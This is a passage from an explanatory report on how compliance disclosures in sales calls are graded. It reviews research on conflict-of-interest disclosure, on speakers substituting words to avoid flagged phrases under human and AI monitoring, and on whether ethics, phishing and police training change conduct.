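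In the table, guesses after disclosure averaged $18.14, almost exactly the true value. This was partly luck, because people tend to underestimate jars of coins and the inflated advice happened to offset that. Some guesses were far too high and others far too low, so the typical guess was worse even though the average was nearly right.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore dealt with this problem in a second experiment, closer to a scripted call, in which 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers with a disclosed conflict had to copy out by hand a set sentence beginning "As an advisor, I am required to inform you". The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advice averaged $204,000 when interests matched, $236,000 with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one, so an AI grader checking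 for the required sentence would have given full marks to the advisers whose advice was least accurate on average. Estimators discounted the advice much more after disclosure, which was the right thing to do in this experiment, but they still earned over a third less than estimators who had not been warned.

### Moral licensing

Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the extra exaggeration. *Moral licensing* is the sense that having disclosed a conflict permits more biased advice. Most advisers want to earn money, but some sense of duty to the client normally restrains them. Misleading the client feels fairer once she has been warned. In *strategic exaggeration*, an adviser who expects the client to discount his advice by $5 adds $5 beforehand, without any change in his sense of duty. The coin and house experiments cannot separate the two, since both predict higher numbers after disclosure.

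If moral licensing is at work, a score that rewards reciting the disclosure could make it worse, because the trainee would have official confirmation that he had done his duty to the customer. This is a guess that no experiment described here tested. Strategic exaggeration is less of a worry for disclosures such as a debt collector's identity, which give the listener no reason to discount a recommendation.

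Clients do badly because knowing that advice is biased doesn't tell them by how much, and because a number influences their judgment even when they distrust it. Cain describes a further experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the person who supplied the figure wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others read a vague notice, modeled on firms' boilerplate, that the person might have been trying to influence them. The answers followed the suggested figures, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

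### Later experiments

The effect on advisers has held up better than the effect on clients. A direct replication of the house experiment again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no sign that clients made worse estimates. In the pooled data from both experiments, clients were still financially worse off with disclosure. Another laboratory experiment found neither moral licensing nor strategic exaggeration, and disclosure hurt the adviser.

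Other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers had reputations to protect, or when clients could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. The advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, and many gave advice outside it, so clients could see that they had lied. In the coin experiment, most exaggerated advice was still plausible. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection fits sales calls well. An agent who recommends a slightly unsuitable health plan can nearly always give a reason for it and may believe that reason.

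The most serious qualification is that the effect of disclosure may depend on who the advisers are. Sah (2019) argues in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* that disclosure reminds people of the prevailing norm in their setting. Research participants playing financial advisers tended to become more biased after disclosure, while those playing medical advisers became less so. Real financial and medical professionals typically became less biased, which Sah attributes to norms that put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that some of Sah's medical scenarios left advisers no plausible excuse for bad advice, so norms may not explain the difference. A new hire in a sales team probably falls between the research participants and the professionals, and may learn the norm from what the firm scores.

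Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest could trust the advice less yet feel more obliged to follow it. Rejecting the advice now looked like accusing the adviser or refusing to help him earn his fee. According to Cain and Banker, the pressure eases when people can decline out of the adviser's sight. A firm could make this possible by letting customers decide after the call.

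### What insurance agents did in India

A study found that real insurance agents responded to disclosure in a different way, which no check on wording would catch. In July 2010 the Indian regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on one product, a life insurance policy with savings invested in shares. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent trained people posing as customers to ask about that product before and after the change.

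Agents had recommended the product in 80 to 90 percent of visits before they had to disclose their commissions on it. The figure then dropped at once to between 40 and 65 percent. Most of the agents who stopped recommending it turned to whole life policies, which paid high commissions that they did not have to disclose. Agents were no more likely than before to suggest term insurance, which pays out only on death within a set period. By the researchers' calculation, term insurance plus a savings account could be worth more than six times as much to the customer as a whole life policy.

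The visits after the change included more agents from the state-owned insurer than those before it, but the researchers still found a fall of 19 percentage points after adjusting for such differences. An agent who switches to the product without a disclosure requirement has no required disclosure to make, so his transcript would show no omissions.

### Remedies

Giving customers access to another adviser helps more than rewording the disclosure. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) ran an online version of the coin task with simulated advice based on the original results. Disclosure improved people's guesses when an unbiased adviser was also available, and having one mattered more than anything else he tested. But people were poor judges of when they needed one. Anagol and colleagues similarly found that when customers needed term insurance but initially favored whole life, agents were about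 10 percent more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if the customer mentioned having already spoken to another agent.

By this reasoning, the most useful part of the Medicare disclaimer is probably its referral to Medicare, and callers lost a useful referral when sellers no longer had to mention the state counseling programs.

A simpler remedy is to tell clients why the adviser is making the disclosure. Clients may take a disclosure as a sign of honesty, and Taha and Petrocelli, in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when the adviser added that the law required the disclosure. But the handwritten sentence in the house experiment already included the words "I am required", and clients there still discounted the advice too little.

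### Teach-back

In *teach-back*, a method from medicine, the speaker asks the listener to explain a point in their own words, corrects anything that is wrong and asks again. Doctors and nurses use it when they explain medicines, discharge instructions or the risks of an operation. They usually present it as a test of their own explanation, so that patients don't feel examined. Studies have generally found that patients remember and understand more this way, but the evidence that they are healthier afterwards is less consistent. Teach-back also makes the conversation longer.

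Researchers test whether people understand a Miranda warning by asking them to paraphrase it. Teach-back uses much the same test during the conversation, while the speaker can still correct a misunderstanding. Suppose an adviser asks a client what would happen if she withdrew her money from an annuity next year. If she answers "I'd lose the interest" when she would actually lose 7 percent of her savings, the adviser has found a misunderstanding that an "OK" would have hidden.

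Teach-back also leaves evidence in the transcript that a grader can use. The rubric would have to require the customer to state the fact, since otherwise trainees would soon learn to ask "So you're happy that there's a surrender charge?" A customer can also repeat a sentence without understanding it, so a question about her own situation is a better test than a request to repeat the point. In practice sessions, the simulated customer may paraphrase perfectly after a poor explanation, because the underlying language model can already explain a surrender charge. Scores for teach-back in simulation can therefore show that the trainee asks the right question, but not that a real customer would have understood.

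### What to grade by wording

Grading the wording is reasonable when the listener only needs to hear the statement, or when the rule fixes the text. A caller who is told that she is speaking to a debt collector, or is given Medicare's phone number, can use the information without working anything out. The grader should still check that the statement was audible and came at the right time.

Customers have to apply some disclosures to their own case, such as those about risks, surrender charges, the cost of renewing a loan and the waiver of a legal right. For these, a firm should award most of the points for what the customer can explain afterwards and few or none for reciting the disclosure, even if it also checks that the agent gave any mandatory text.

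Conflicts of interest need a third kind of check, on the advice itself. The estimators in the house experiment understood the disclosure well enough to discount the advice heavily, but the disclosure still cost them money. Grading the words or the listener's understanding would have missed the problem because it was in the advice. A firm could test for this in practice sessions by giving the trainee the same customer twice, with the higher commission on the suitable product the first time and on the unsuitable one the second, and comparing the recommendations.

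## How speakers adapt to flagged phrases

A trainee whose AI grader deducts 20 points whenever he says "guaranteed" will probably stop saying it within a few attempts. Whether this helps the customer depends on what he says instead. He may stop making promises, or he may say "you can sleep easy with this one". The second response is *substitution*, in which a speaker replaces a penalized phrase with other words that mean the same thing.

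Trainees can replace a flagged phrase with another without bad intent. Some practice software supplies the replacement, as when the sample feedback told an adviser to say "protected". Nobody appears to have measured how often trainees do this. The closest evidence on how people adapt to a known list comes from companies' reports to investors.

### A published list of negative words

Many investment firms use software to count the negative words in the annual and quarterly reports that American public companies file with the SEC. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether companies change their wording when they expect software to read it. At least one executive has changed how he speaks for this reason. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the fund manager Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up on and that could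 affect his firm's share price.

The study relies on the difference between two word lists. Researchers had long counted negative words with a general psychological dictionary from Harvard. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial reports, because almost three-quarters of the Harvard dictionary's negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. Investors widely adopted the new list in their software, and companies could read it too.

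In a 2022 draft of the paper, Cao and colleagues measured machine readership using the SEC's log of requests for filings. If one internet address downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, they counted its requests as machine downloads, along with any that the log attributed to web crawlers. A company's expected machine readership was the average number of machine downloads its filings had received over the previous four quarters, on a logarithmic scale. Only downloads in a filing's first week counted.

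Machine downloads of filings rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78 percent of all downloads. Among investment firms, Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade by algorithm, downloaded the most. Software may not have analysed every filing it downloaded, so these counts are an upper limit on how much it analysed. But trades tended to follow a filing sooner when expected machine downloads were higher.

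Cao and colleagues then compared filings from 2004 to 2010 with filings from 2012 to 2016, using an equation of this form:

N = β₁ × (M × P) + β₂ × M + other terms

N is the number of listed negative words per 100 words, and M is expected machine readership. P is 0 for the earlier filings and 1 for the later ones. The other terms account for the year, human downloads, the company's size and finances, and lasting differences between companies. If companies with many machine readers began to avoid the listed words after the list was published, β₁ should be negative.

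For the Loughran–McDonald words, β₁ was −0.050. One standard deviation of M is 1.763, which corresponds to about six times as many machine downloads. Use of these words therefore fell further after 2011 at a company one standard deviation higher on M, by 0.050 × 1.763, or about 0.09 words per 100. The table shows the same calculation for the Harvard list and four other lists that Loughran and McDonald published.

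| Words counted | Average per 10,000 words | Extra change after 2011 | Percentage change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Negative, finance list | 163 | −9 | −5% |
| Negative, Harvard list | 404 | +5 | +1% |
| Litigation, such as "claimant" | 97 | −10 | −10% |
| Uncertainty, such as "contingency" | 143 | −4 | −3% |
| Weak confidence, such as "could" | 52 | −6 | −12% |
| Strong confidence, such as "must" | 30 | −1 | −4% |

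Companies with more machine readers used fewer words from all the finance lists but slightly more Harvard words, as we would expect if writers were replacing listed words with unlisted ones. One sentence in the 2022 draft describes the swap backwards, but the results are clear. Cao and colleagues counted words and did not trace individual sentences, so substitution is an inference. When they compared companies within an industry instead of each company with itself over time, the finance list result was similar, but the rise in Harvard words was too small to distinguish from chance.

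Until 2011, the use of negative words followed the same trend in the third of filings with the most expected machine downloads and the third with the fewest. The trends diverged only then, which suggests that companies with many machine readers weren't already cutting negative words faster than others. Companies may have had less bad news after the financial crisis, but the result held when the researchers accounted for restructurings, corrections to past accounts and forced departures of chief executives.

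Investors would want to see some of the words that became rarer. Across all companies, the words that fell most, by 10 to 35 percent, included "restatement", "misstatement", "alleged" and "omitted". The fall in words like "could" is more worrying for sales calls, because "could" often conveys the warning, as in "you could get back less than you put in". A rubric that penalized hesitant language would also discourage that word.

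The threat of lawsuits seems to restrain this behavior. Companies in the quarter of industries with the highest litigation risk shifted away from the finance list's words, relative to Harvard's, about 40 percent less than other companies did. Companies that were about to raise money shifted more, though the evidence for this is weaker. A firm that wants trainees to stop implying promises may therefore need to penalize them for misleading a customer in any words, as well as for using particular phrases.

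The listed words also became less useful for predicting share returns after 2011. Campbell's law would predict this, but ordinary trading could also cause it, because published methods for predicting returns often stop working once investors use them.

The writers who made these modest changes had lawyers and weeks to draft, and they received no scores. Trainees see a score after each practice call, so they could adapt much faster.

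### When software reads whole sentences

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that accounts for word order and context. Anyone could download it, but unlike the 2011 dictionary, it had no list of words to avoid. Cao and colleagues used a version trained on financial text to label each sentence in the part of the annual report where managers discuss results.

The SEC had stopped publishing its download log in 2017, so the study used two other measures of machine readership. The first was the share of a company owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs in the past five years. The second was the proportion of people with information technology degrees in the states where the company's investors had their headquarters, a proportion the company could hardly influence.

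On both measures, companies with more AI-equipped investors cut their share of negative sentences more than other companies did after BERT's release. The comparison covers only 2016, 2017 and 2019, so it includes just one year after the release. The researchers also could not tell whether managers had reworded bad news or left it out.

Without a list of flagged phrases, managers can still adapt to a model by testing drafts on it. Cao and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that investor relations departments already use software this way. Trainees can do the same with a practice tool.

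### Codes and guesses

Social media users adapt to lists of flagged phrases without having seen them. On TikTok and other platforms, people write "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" and "seggs" for "sex" because they believe moderation software will hide posts that contain the usual words. They have to guess which words are risky, so they may avoid some that the platform allows. People discussing how to prevent suicide also use these substitutes, so a filter meant for harmful posts changes their language too.

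Such codes have limited use in selling, because a code works only if the listener knows it. Two traders can agree on a private word for a forbidden deal, but an adviser who wants a new client to feel safe has to use ordinary English. Euphemism is therefore more likely in customer calls, and a language model should recognize a common euphemism more easily than a private code.

People also adapt to their general idea of what AI assessors score highly. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, many of whom imagined applying for a job or a college place. Participants told that an AI would assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those told that a human would.

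In one study, people described themselves on a seven-point scale of analytical thinking. Those who expected no assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. If an employer had required a score of 6, 27 percent of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment. Some of that 27 percent is probably due to ordinary inconsistency, since people answered at least four days apart.

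These participants did not know what the AI rewarded and assumed it preferred analysis to feeling. The effect reversed when the researchers asked people to write down why an algorithm might also consider emotion and intuition. In another study, telling participants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The effects were mostly small, and the studies concerned self-description, not conduct with customers. A field test on the freelancing site Upwork found a similar difference among 278 applicants, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. In one exploratory analysis, people under AI assessment also presented themselves as giving less weight to ethical and social considerations. In compliance training, trainees who assume software scores only facts might drop a sentence that acknowledges a client's worry, even if the rubric gives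 credit for it. Telling trainees what the grader measures would correct such mistakes but also make the grader easier to game.

### Why financial firms are adding language models

Financial firms must monitor much of what their staff write and say, and many have relied on *lexicons*, lists of suspicious words and phrases. Lexicons have the weaknesses of any word matcher, and the consultancy Capco's *Quarterly Surveillance Newsletter Edition 6* (2026) adds that they struggle with coded language, euphemism and meaning that depends on context. It argues that AI can catch insinuation and deliberately indirect phrasing and copes better with many languages. Capco advises firms on surveillance, so it has an interest in their switching to AI, but its description of what lexicons miss matches the evidence on substitution.

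Regulators have not prevented firms from using AI for surveillance. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published a survey of 30 regulators and self-regulatory bodies in a March 2025 consultation report. In it, 53 percent reported that firms were using AI for surveillance and fraud detection or might do so soon, a category broader than monitoring conversations. In a speech published as *Composing the future*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) welcomes language models in surveillance as long as firms maintain strong governance, oversight and testing. The FCA also holds firms responsible for how their models behave.

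American guidance is similar. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, says that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. A firm that relies on generative AI for supervision may need to consider the model's reliability and accuracy in its procedures. FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs, recording the model version, and having people check the results. It does not tell firms to abandon lexicons. In May 2026, IOSCO published tools for supervisors that cover technologies from older machine learning to AI agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) notes that these tools are not binding.

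Firms still hesitate to rely on AI because they must be able to explain their monitoring to a supervisor. Paul (2026), in *AI in communications Surveillance*, describes a June meeting of about forty compliance and surveillance leaders, hosted by the software vendor VoxSmart, where the main obstacle was doubt that firms could prove they were in control of the AI. Lexicons are weaker detectors, but anyone can see which word set off an alert. Many firms are therefore adding AI to their lexicons instead of replacing them. The law firm Linklaters reports in *FCA finds senior managers among those breaching communication policies* that firms have updated their lexicons and added language processing.

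### Where substitution goes next

The simplest substitution fails against a model that judges meaning. The table compares how a word list and a capable language model would probably treat four invented statements an adviser might make about a fund that can lose money.

| What the adviser says | Word list | Language model reading the transcript | What the client may believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your money is guaranteed." | Flags it | Flags it | I can't lose |
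| "You can sleep easy with this one." | Misses it | Flags it | I can't lose |
| "None of my clients has ever lost money in it." | Misses it | May accept it if nothing contradicts it | I'm very unlikely to lose |
| "I have to say it's not guaranteed," with a laugh | Flags it wrongly | Accepts it | The warning is a formality |

An adviser can still mislead a client, but he needs a suitable fact or a particular tone of voice, which takes more skill than swapping one word. For many trainees, the easiest way to avoid a flag will then be to stop making the promise, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. That would be an improvement, though no study appears to have compared how much substitution occurs under word lists and under language models.

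Companies may already be adapting their tone of voice too. Cao and colleagues used software to rate managers' voices in about 43,000 recorded calls with investors from 2010 to 2016. Managers sounded more positive at companies with more machine readers, by 0.28 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of machine readership. The researchers controlled for how far earnings had beaten forecasts, but they made no before-and-after comparison for this result. Software that analyses sound could detect the laugh in the last row, which would give speakers a reason to practice sounding sincere.

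Staff can also move a conversation to a channel the software doesn't monitor. More than 100 firms have paid the SEC over $2 billion in total for record-keeping and monitoring failures linked to unapproved messaging, according to Macfarlanes' *Off-channel communications in financial services*. A 2025 FCA review of 11 wholesale banks found 178 breaches of communication policies in a year, 41 percent of them by directors or senior managers, according to RegTech Analyst's *FCA non-financial misconduct*. Many people probably use a personal phone for convenience, not to hide anything. Even so, Linklaters reports that firms now look for "channel hopping", or moving from recorded to unrecorded channels, and treat unusually low use of approved apps as a possible sign.

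Better language models can't stop staff from leaving the recorded line, and stricter monitoring may give them another reason to do so. Training software can't detect this behavior because a trainee in a simulated call has no other channel to use.

### Words that nobody needs to say

Some rules are meant to stop people from using certain words. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors to use obscene or profane language to harass people. A collector who stops swearing at debtors because software deducts points has mostly complied with that provision, whatever he thinks of it. The habit also helps when he is too tired and angry to reason about the law's purpose. He could switch to insults that aren't on any list, but the Act also covers other abusive language.

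Adapting to software can also be useful. Companies whose filings had more machine readers formatted them so that software could extract the tables and numbers more easily, which Cao and colleagues call harmless or even welcome.

Substituting another phrase for a flagged one might even protect clients. "Guaranteed" sounds like a legal commitment, and some clients who would rely on it may be more skeptical of "you can sleep easy". But a client who later complains has a stronger case if the recording contains the word "guaranteed", so the substitute may also make it harder for her to prove what the adviser promised.

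Before adding a phrase to the list, a firm can ask whether an honest speaker would ever need it. Collectors never need profanity, so a cheap word list is enough, and a language model adds little beyond catching unlisted insults. But advisers need "guaranteed" to describe an annuity's guaranteed income and to tell clients that a fund has no guarantee, and they need "loss" and "could" even more. Penalizing every use of these words would repeat the mistake made with trainee B, who lost points for warning her client.

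## What compliance training changes in conduct

Companies usually use a quiz to check what staff learned from training in legal and ethical rules, and some also ask staff about their attitudes. But a broker can know that he must explain surrender charges, agree that clients deserve to hear about them, and still skip them when he is one sale short of his monthly target. A few researchers have therefore measured what people did at work after training, mostly in studies of investment advisers, employees who receive scam emails, and police officers.

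### An exam with fewer questions on ethics

Americans who sell investments and also want to sell investment advice have to pass further exams, such as the Series 66. Until the end of 2009, 80 percent of its questions covered rules and ethics, including the adviser's duty to put the client's interests first, and 20 percent were technical. From January 2010, each category made up half of the exam. The new outline, NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011), lists technical topics such as debt-to-equity ratios, internal rates of return and inflation risk.

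Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used this change to compare advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which had more on ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives from 2007 to 2017 (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*). About one in twelve had a record of misconduct, ranging from failing to tell a customer about a risk to forging signatures or theft.

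The difference remained when the researchers looked separately at offenses such as fraud and theft, which nobody needs an exam to recognize as wrong. This suggests that the older exam did more than teach rules that advisers might otherwise have broken by accident. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that it also changed what advisers regarded as acceptable. Sutherland suggested in a statement from MIT Sloan that ethics training makes people value their reputation more and makes misconduct psychologically harder.

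The exam made the most difference to the least experienced advisers and little or none to those who already had misconduct on their records. According to Walsh's MIT Sloan article *Can ethics be taught?*, which shares the study's title, the exam often had no effect in firms where misconduct was common. If so, a firm can expect a course to do more for new hires than for an established sales team with a history of misconduct.

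Advisers who had passed the older exam were also the most likely to leave Wells Fargo after the public learned in 2016 that the bank had opened millions of fake accounts. Across the industry, they were 6.5 percent more likely than other advisers to leave firms before a major scandal broke. No exam or score rewarded them for leaving, so this is some of the best evidence that the effect went beyond pleasing an examiner.

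The comparison was not randomized, so people who qualified before and after 2010 may differ in other ways. The researchers adjusted for experience and considered whether the new exam had attracted different candidates, but thought this could not explain the whole result. The exam's difficulty may also have changed. The pass mark for a related exam, the Series 65, rose from 68.5 to 72 percent on the same day, according to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010). But a harder exam should, if anything, have kept out weaker candidates and made the later group look better.

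The study also measured only misconduct that reached an adviser's record. An adviser who learned to word a bad recommendation carefully might attract fewer complaints without treating clients any better. Sutherland also notes that the study did not assess whether advisers who answered more technical questions gave better recommendations.

This result supports teaching to a test. When 80 percent of the questions concerned ethics, candidates had a reason to study mostly ethics, and their later conduct was better. But everyone in both groups had passed, and the study compares the content of two exams, so it can't show whether an adviser who scored 95 percent behaved better than one who barely passed.

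### Fake scam emails at a health system

*Phishing* emails imitate a trusted sender to get people to click on a link or reveal a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. These exercises record how people behave during ordinary work, when they don't know they are being tested, though avoiding a bad link is a much simpler task than explaining an annuity.

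Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed an eight-month randomized trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Each month an employee received one fake email. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. The other four groups saw one of these lessons:

- a page of general advice
- general questions to answer about an example email
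- a page of advice about the email that had just fooled them
- questions about that email

Employees in the four training groups failed less often than the control group, but by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. Their odds of failing were 9.5 percent lower. None of the four lessons was consistently better than the others, so tailoring the advice to the employee's own mistake made little difference.

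The wording of the email mattered much more than the training. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in August could report a 94 percent fall in its click rate without teaching anyone anything. Some earlier studies that reported success had no untrained control group, so this could explain their results.

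More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but didn't finish it. This comparison was no longer randomized, because employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful.

Ho and colleagues give a reason to think that the interactive lesson itself helped. If employees who finished it did better only because they were more careful, those who finished the pages of plain advice should also have done better, and they did not. But finishing a page of advice took only a click at the end, while finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, so the people who finished the interactive lessons may have been more diligent. The result is encouraging, but it does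 not prove that forcing everyone to finish would cut failures by 19 percent.

Among employees who received plain advice, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of failing a later test. This is probably partly because only people who kept clicking on fake emails could complete several lessons. The same pattern did not appear with interactive lessons, though, so the advice pages themselves may have done some harm.

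The health system also required an annual online security course with videos and quizzes. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because nearly everyone had taken the course and a small but permanent benefit would produce the same result. Ho and colleagues assumed that any benefit would fade, since earlier studies had found that security quiz scores rise after a course and return to their old level within about five months.

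Those earlier studies show how a quiz can mislead an employer. People who had just taken a course were better at answering security questions and at picking phishing emails out of a set. But people taking a quiz know that some of the emails are fake, whereas an employee at work has to become suspicious without a prompt, while thinking about something else.

### A lesson that may have backfired

An earlier field study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that training made employees slightly more likely to fall for phishing. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A random half of the employees saw an optional training page if they fell for an email.

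Employees in the training group clicked 3,593 times, on roughly 6.1 percent of the emails, while those without training clicked 3,087 times, on roughly 5.2 percent. The training group also took more dangerous actions, such as entering a password (2,730 compared with 2,155), and more of its members clicked on at least two emails (801 compared with 647).

Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire, and some of them had never seen the page. The researchers also note that they tested one voluntary page, which a specialist company had designed to accepted standards, and not mandatory training.

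In the same study, some employees saw a short warning above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious, and they clicked about two-thirds less often than those who saw no warning. A longer warning that listed the reasons was no better. The company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, not on genuine emails that looked odd, so employees could have learned that a warning always meant danger. They might pay less attention in normal use, with many false alarms.

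A warning can help without teaching anything, because it reaches people at the moment they decide. A prompt on an insurance agent's screen during a live call might do the same. But real compliance, as defined here, has to continue when the prompt is gone, and Lain and colleagues did not test whether people who had seen warnings still did better once the warnings were gone.

Ho and colleagues describe a later study by Lain's group in which training reduced failures slightly, but no more than emails that warned of consequences for failing again, so the benefit may have come from the reminder rather than the lesson. In another study, people who had failed at least five tests in two years had to take an intensive course, and afterward they still failed more often than their colleagues. But they had also failed more often before the course, so it may have helped them somewhat.

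### Police officers and actors in Mexico City

Police training comes closer to regulated communication because it teaches people how to speak to the public. Many courses teach *procedural justice*, which means treating people fairly while making decisions about them. Officers learn to let people give their side, be neutral and respectful, and explain their reasons.

*Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales, Santini and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a three-day course with 1,854 officers in Mexico City. The researchers matched 60 police sectors in pairs and randomly chose one sector in each pair for training. The instructors spent much of the first day letting officers talk about their frustrations with the public, because a pilot had shown that officers would not otherwise take the ideas seriously. Officers then practiced in role plays and gave one another feedback.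 After the course, they received a pocket card and, for five weeks, a weekly text message.

About 80 days after the course, trained officers agreed more strongly with its principles, by 0.38 standard deviations. To measure conduct, the researchers sent actors to 488 of the officers between three and twelve months after the training. One actor asked the officer to deal with another, who was supposedly photographing cars and houses or exposing herself in public. Hidden devices recorded the encounters, and officers learned only afterward that they were staged. Neither actor knew which officers had taken the course.

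Observers rated trained officers' conduct 0.21 standard deviations higher than untrained officers' conduct. Trained officers also scored 0.25 standard deviations lower on behavior the course warned against, such as interrupting, mocking or raising their voices to intimidate people. If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical trained officer expressed better attitudes than about 65 percent of untrained officers but behaved better than only about 58 percent. Some of that gap may come from measurement, since one short encounter is an unreliable measure of how an officer usually behaves.

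Some groups of officers changed their attitudes without changing their conduct. Officers in high-crime sectors accepted the principles about as readily as others but did not treat the actors noticeably better. The course improved attitudes whether or not officers were initially keen to help the community, but only the keener half behaved better afterwards. All these officers would have looked like successes in a survey at the end of the course. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers had too few encounters to estimate effects precisely for small groups.

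The main result is also in doubt. For safety reasons, the actors visited only 37 of the 60 sectors and about a quarter of the officers. The difference in conduct was statistically significant in the simpler analyses (p = 0.037), but only marginally so or not at all after the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of each sector. The study is still the closest match to the test that regulated firms need, because the officers did not know they were being measured and had nothing to gain from it.

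### Observers in patrol cars

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested a longer course in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They randomly assigned 28 officers either to a 40-hour course, with a one-hour refresher three months later, or to half a day of training on patrol tactics. They also randomly divided 120 high-crime streets between the two groups for nine months.

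The course raised officers' scores on a survey of what they knew about procedural justice. Observers who did not know which officers had taken it then rode along on 129 shifts and recorded 508 interactions with the public. Trained officers were rated 0.39 standard deviations higher on procedural justice and were disrespectful less often, by 0.51 standard deviations. They also made over 60 percent fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14 percent lower than on the other streets.

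Residents of the trained officers' streets became less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force. But they didn't rate the police as fairer or more legitimate than residents of the other streets did, even though fairness was the subject of the course. Weisburd and colleagues suggest this could be because untrained officers still answered emergency calls there. Trained officers accounted for only about half to three-fifths of police time on those streets.

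With 14 officers in each group, one or two unusual people could have affected the results. Officers also knew an observer was in the car, so the ratings show how well they could behave when watched. The arrest and crime figures don't have this problem, but some of the effect on them may come from the officers' different assignments rather than the 40 hours of teaching. The researchers encouraged trained officers to build trust as well as reduce crime, while the others were to focus only on crime.

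### Checking recordings for what the course taught

Police officers in Oakland, California, took an eight-month course that taught five ways of showing respect during a traffic stop: greeting the driver, giving the reason for the stop early, offering reassurance, expressing concern for the driver's safety and using formal titles. Researchers used language software and expert ratings to look for these habits in body-camera recordings from before and after the course.

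After communication training, Oakland police officers used more of the techniques they had been taught, according to the University of Michigan's *Police body cams can measure effects of officer communication training*. The clearest increases were in concern for safety, reassurance and explicit reasons for the stop. Most body-camera footage goes unwatched, so officers had little reason to perform for it. However, the study compared the same department before and after training, apparently without an untrained group, so other changes in Oakland at the time could have contributed.

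The software and the raters looked for the same five habits that the training taught. An increase in those habits is good evidence that officers used what they had learned, but it doesn't show that drivers felt more respected, since an officer could say "drive safely" in a threatening tone.

A randomized trial in Virginia Beach tested training in *de-escalation*, or calming a tense encounter so that officers don't need force. It measured both the skills taught and how often officers used force. Nix reports in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that researchers watched hundreds of hours of body-camera video and found that trained officers communicated better. But they used force no less often than untrained officers.

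Nix, who worked on the trial, points out that use of force is rare and depends on more than the officer's words, including what the other person does and which calls the officer receives. A trial in one department could therefore miss a modest reduction. The officers may also have used their new skills mostly in encounters that were never going to turn violent. A compliance course could fail in the same way if staff explained things better to easy customers but returned to old habits with confused ones.

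### Why the police courses did better

The courses differ in so many ways that no comparison can isolate the reason for success.

| Training | Time and practice | Follow-up | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing lessons, UC San Diego Health | Usually seconds; questions in some versions | A new lesson after each failure | 1.7 points fewer failures |
| Phishing page, ETH Zurich study | Optional page with quizzes | Same page after each failure | Slightly more failures |
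| Mexico City police | Three days with role play | Five weekly text messages | 0.21 standard deviations better |
| Police in three US cities | Five days with role play | One-hour refresher | 0.39 standard deviations better |
| Oakland police | Eight-month course on five habits | Not reported | More of the taught habits |
| Virginia Beach police | De-escalation course | Not reported | Better communication, no less force |

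Time and practice are the obvious explanation, since officers spent days on the subject and rehearsed it with other people, while most employees closed the phishing lesson almost at once. Follow-up alone is clearly not enough, since the phishing programs repeated their lessons for months. In Mexico City, officers' attitudes appeared to improve more when their managers had also taken the course, though the estimate was imprecise. Together with the adviser study, this suggests that a course works better when the people around the trainee behave as it recommends.

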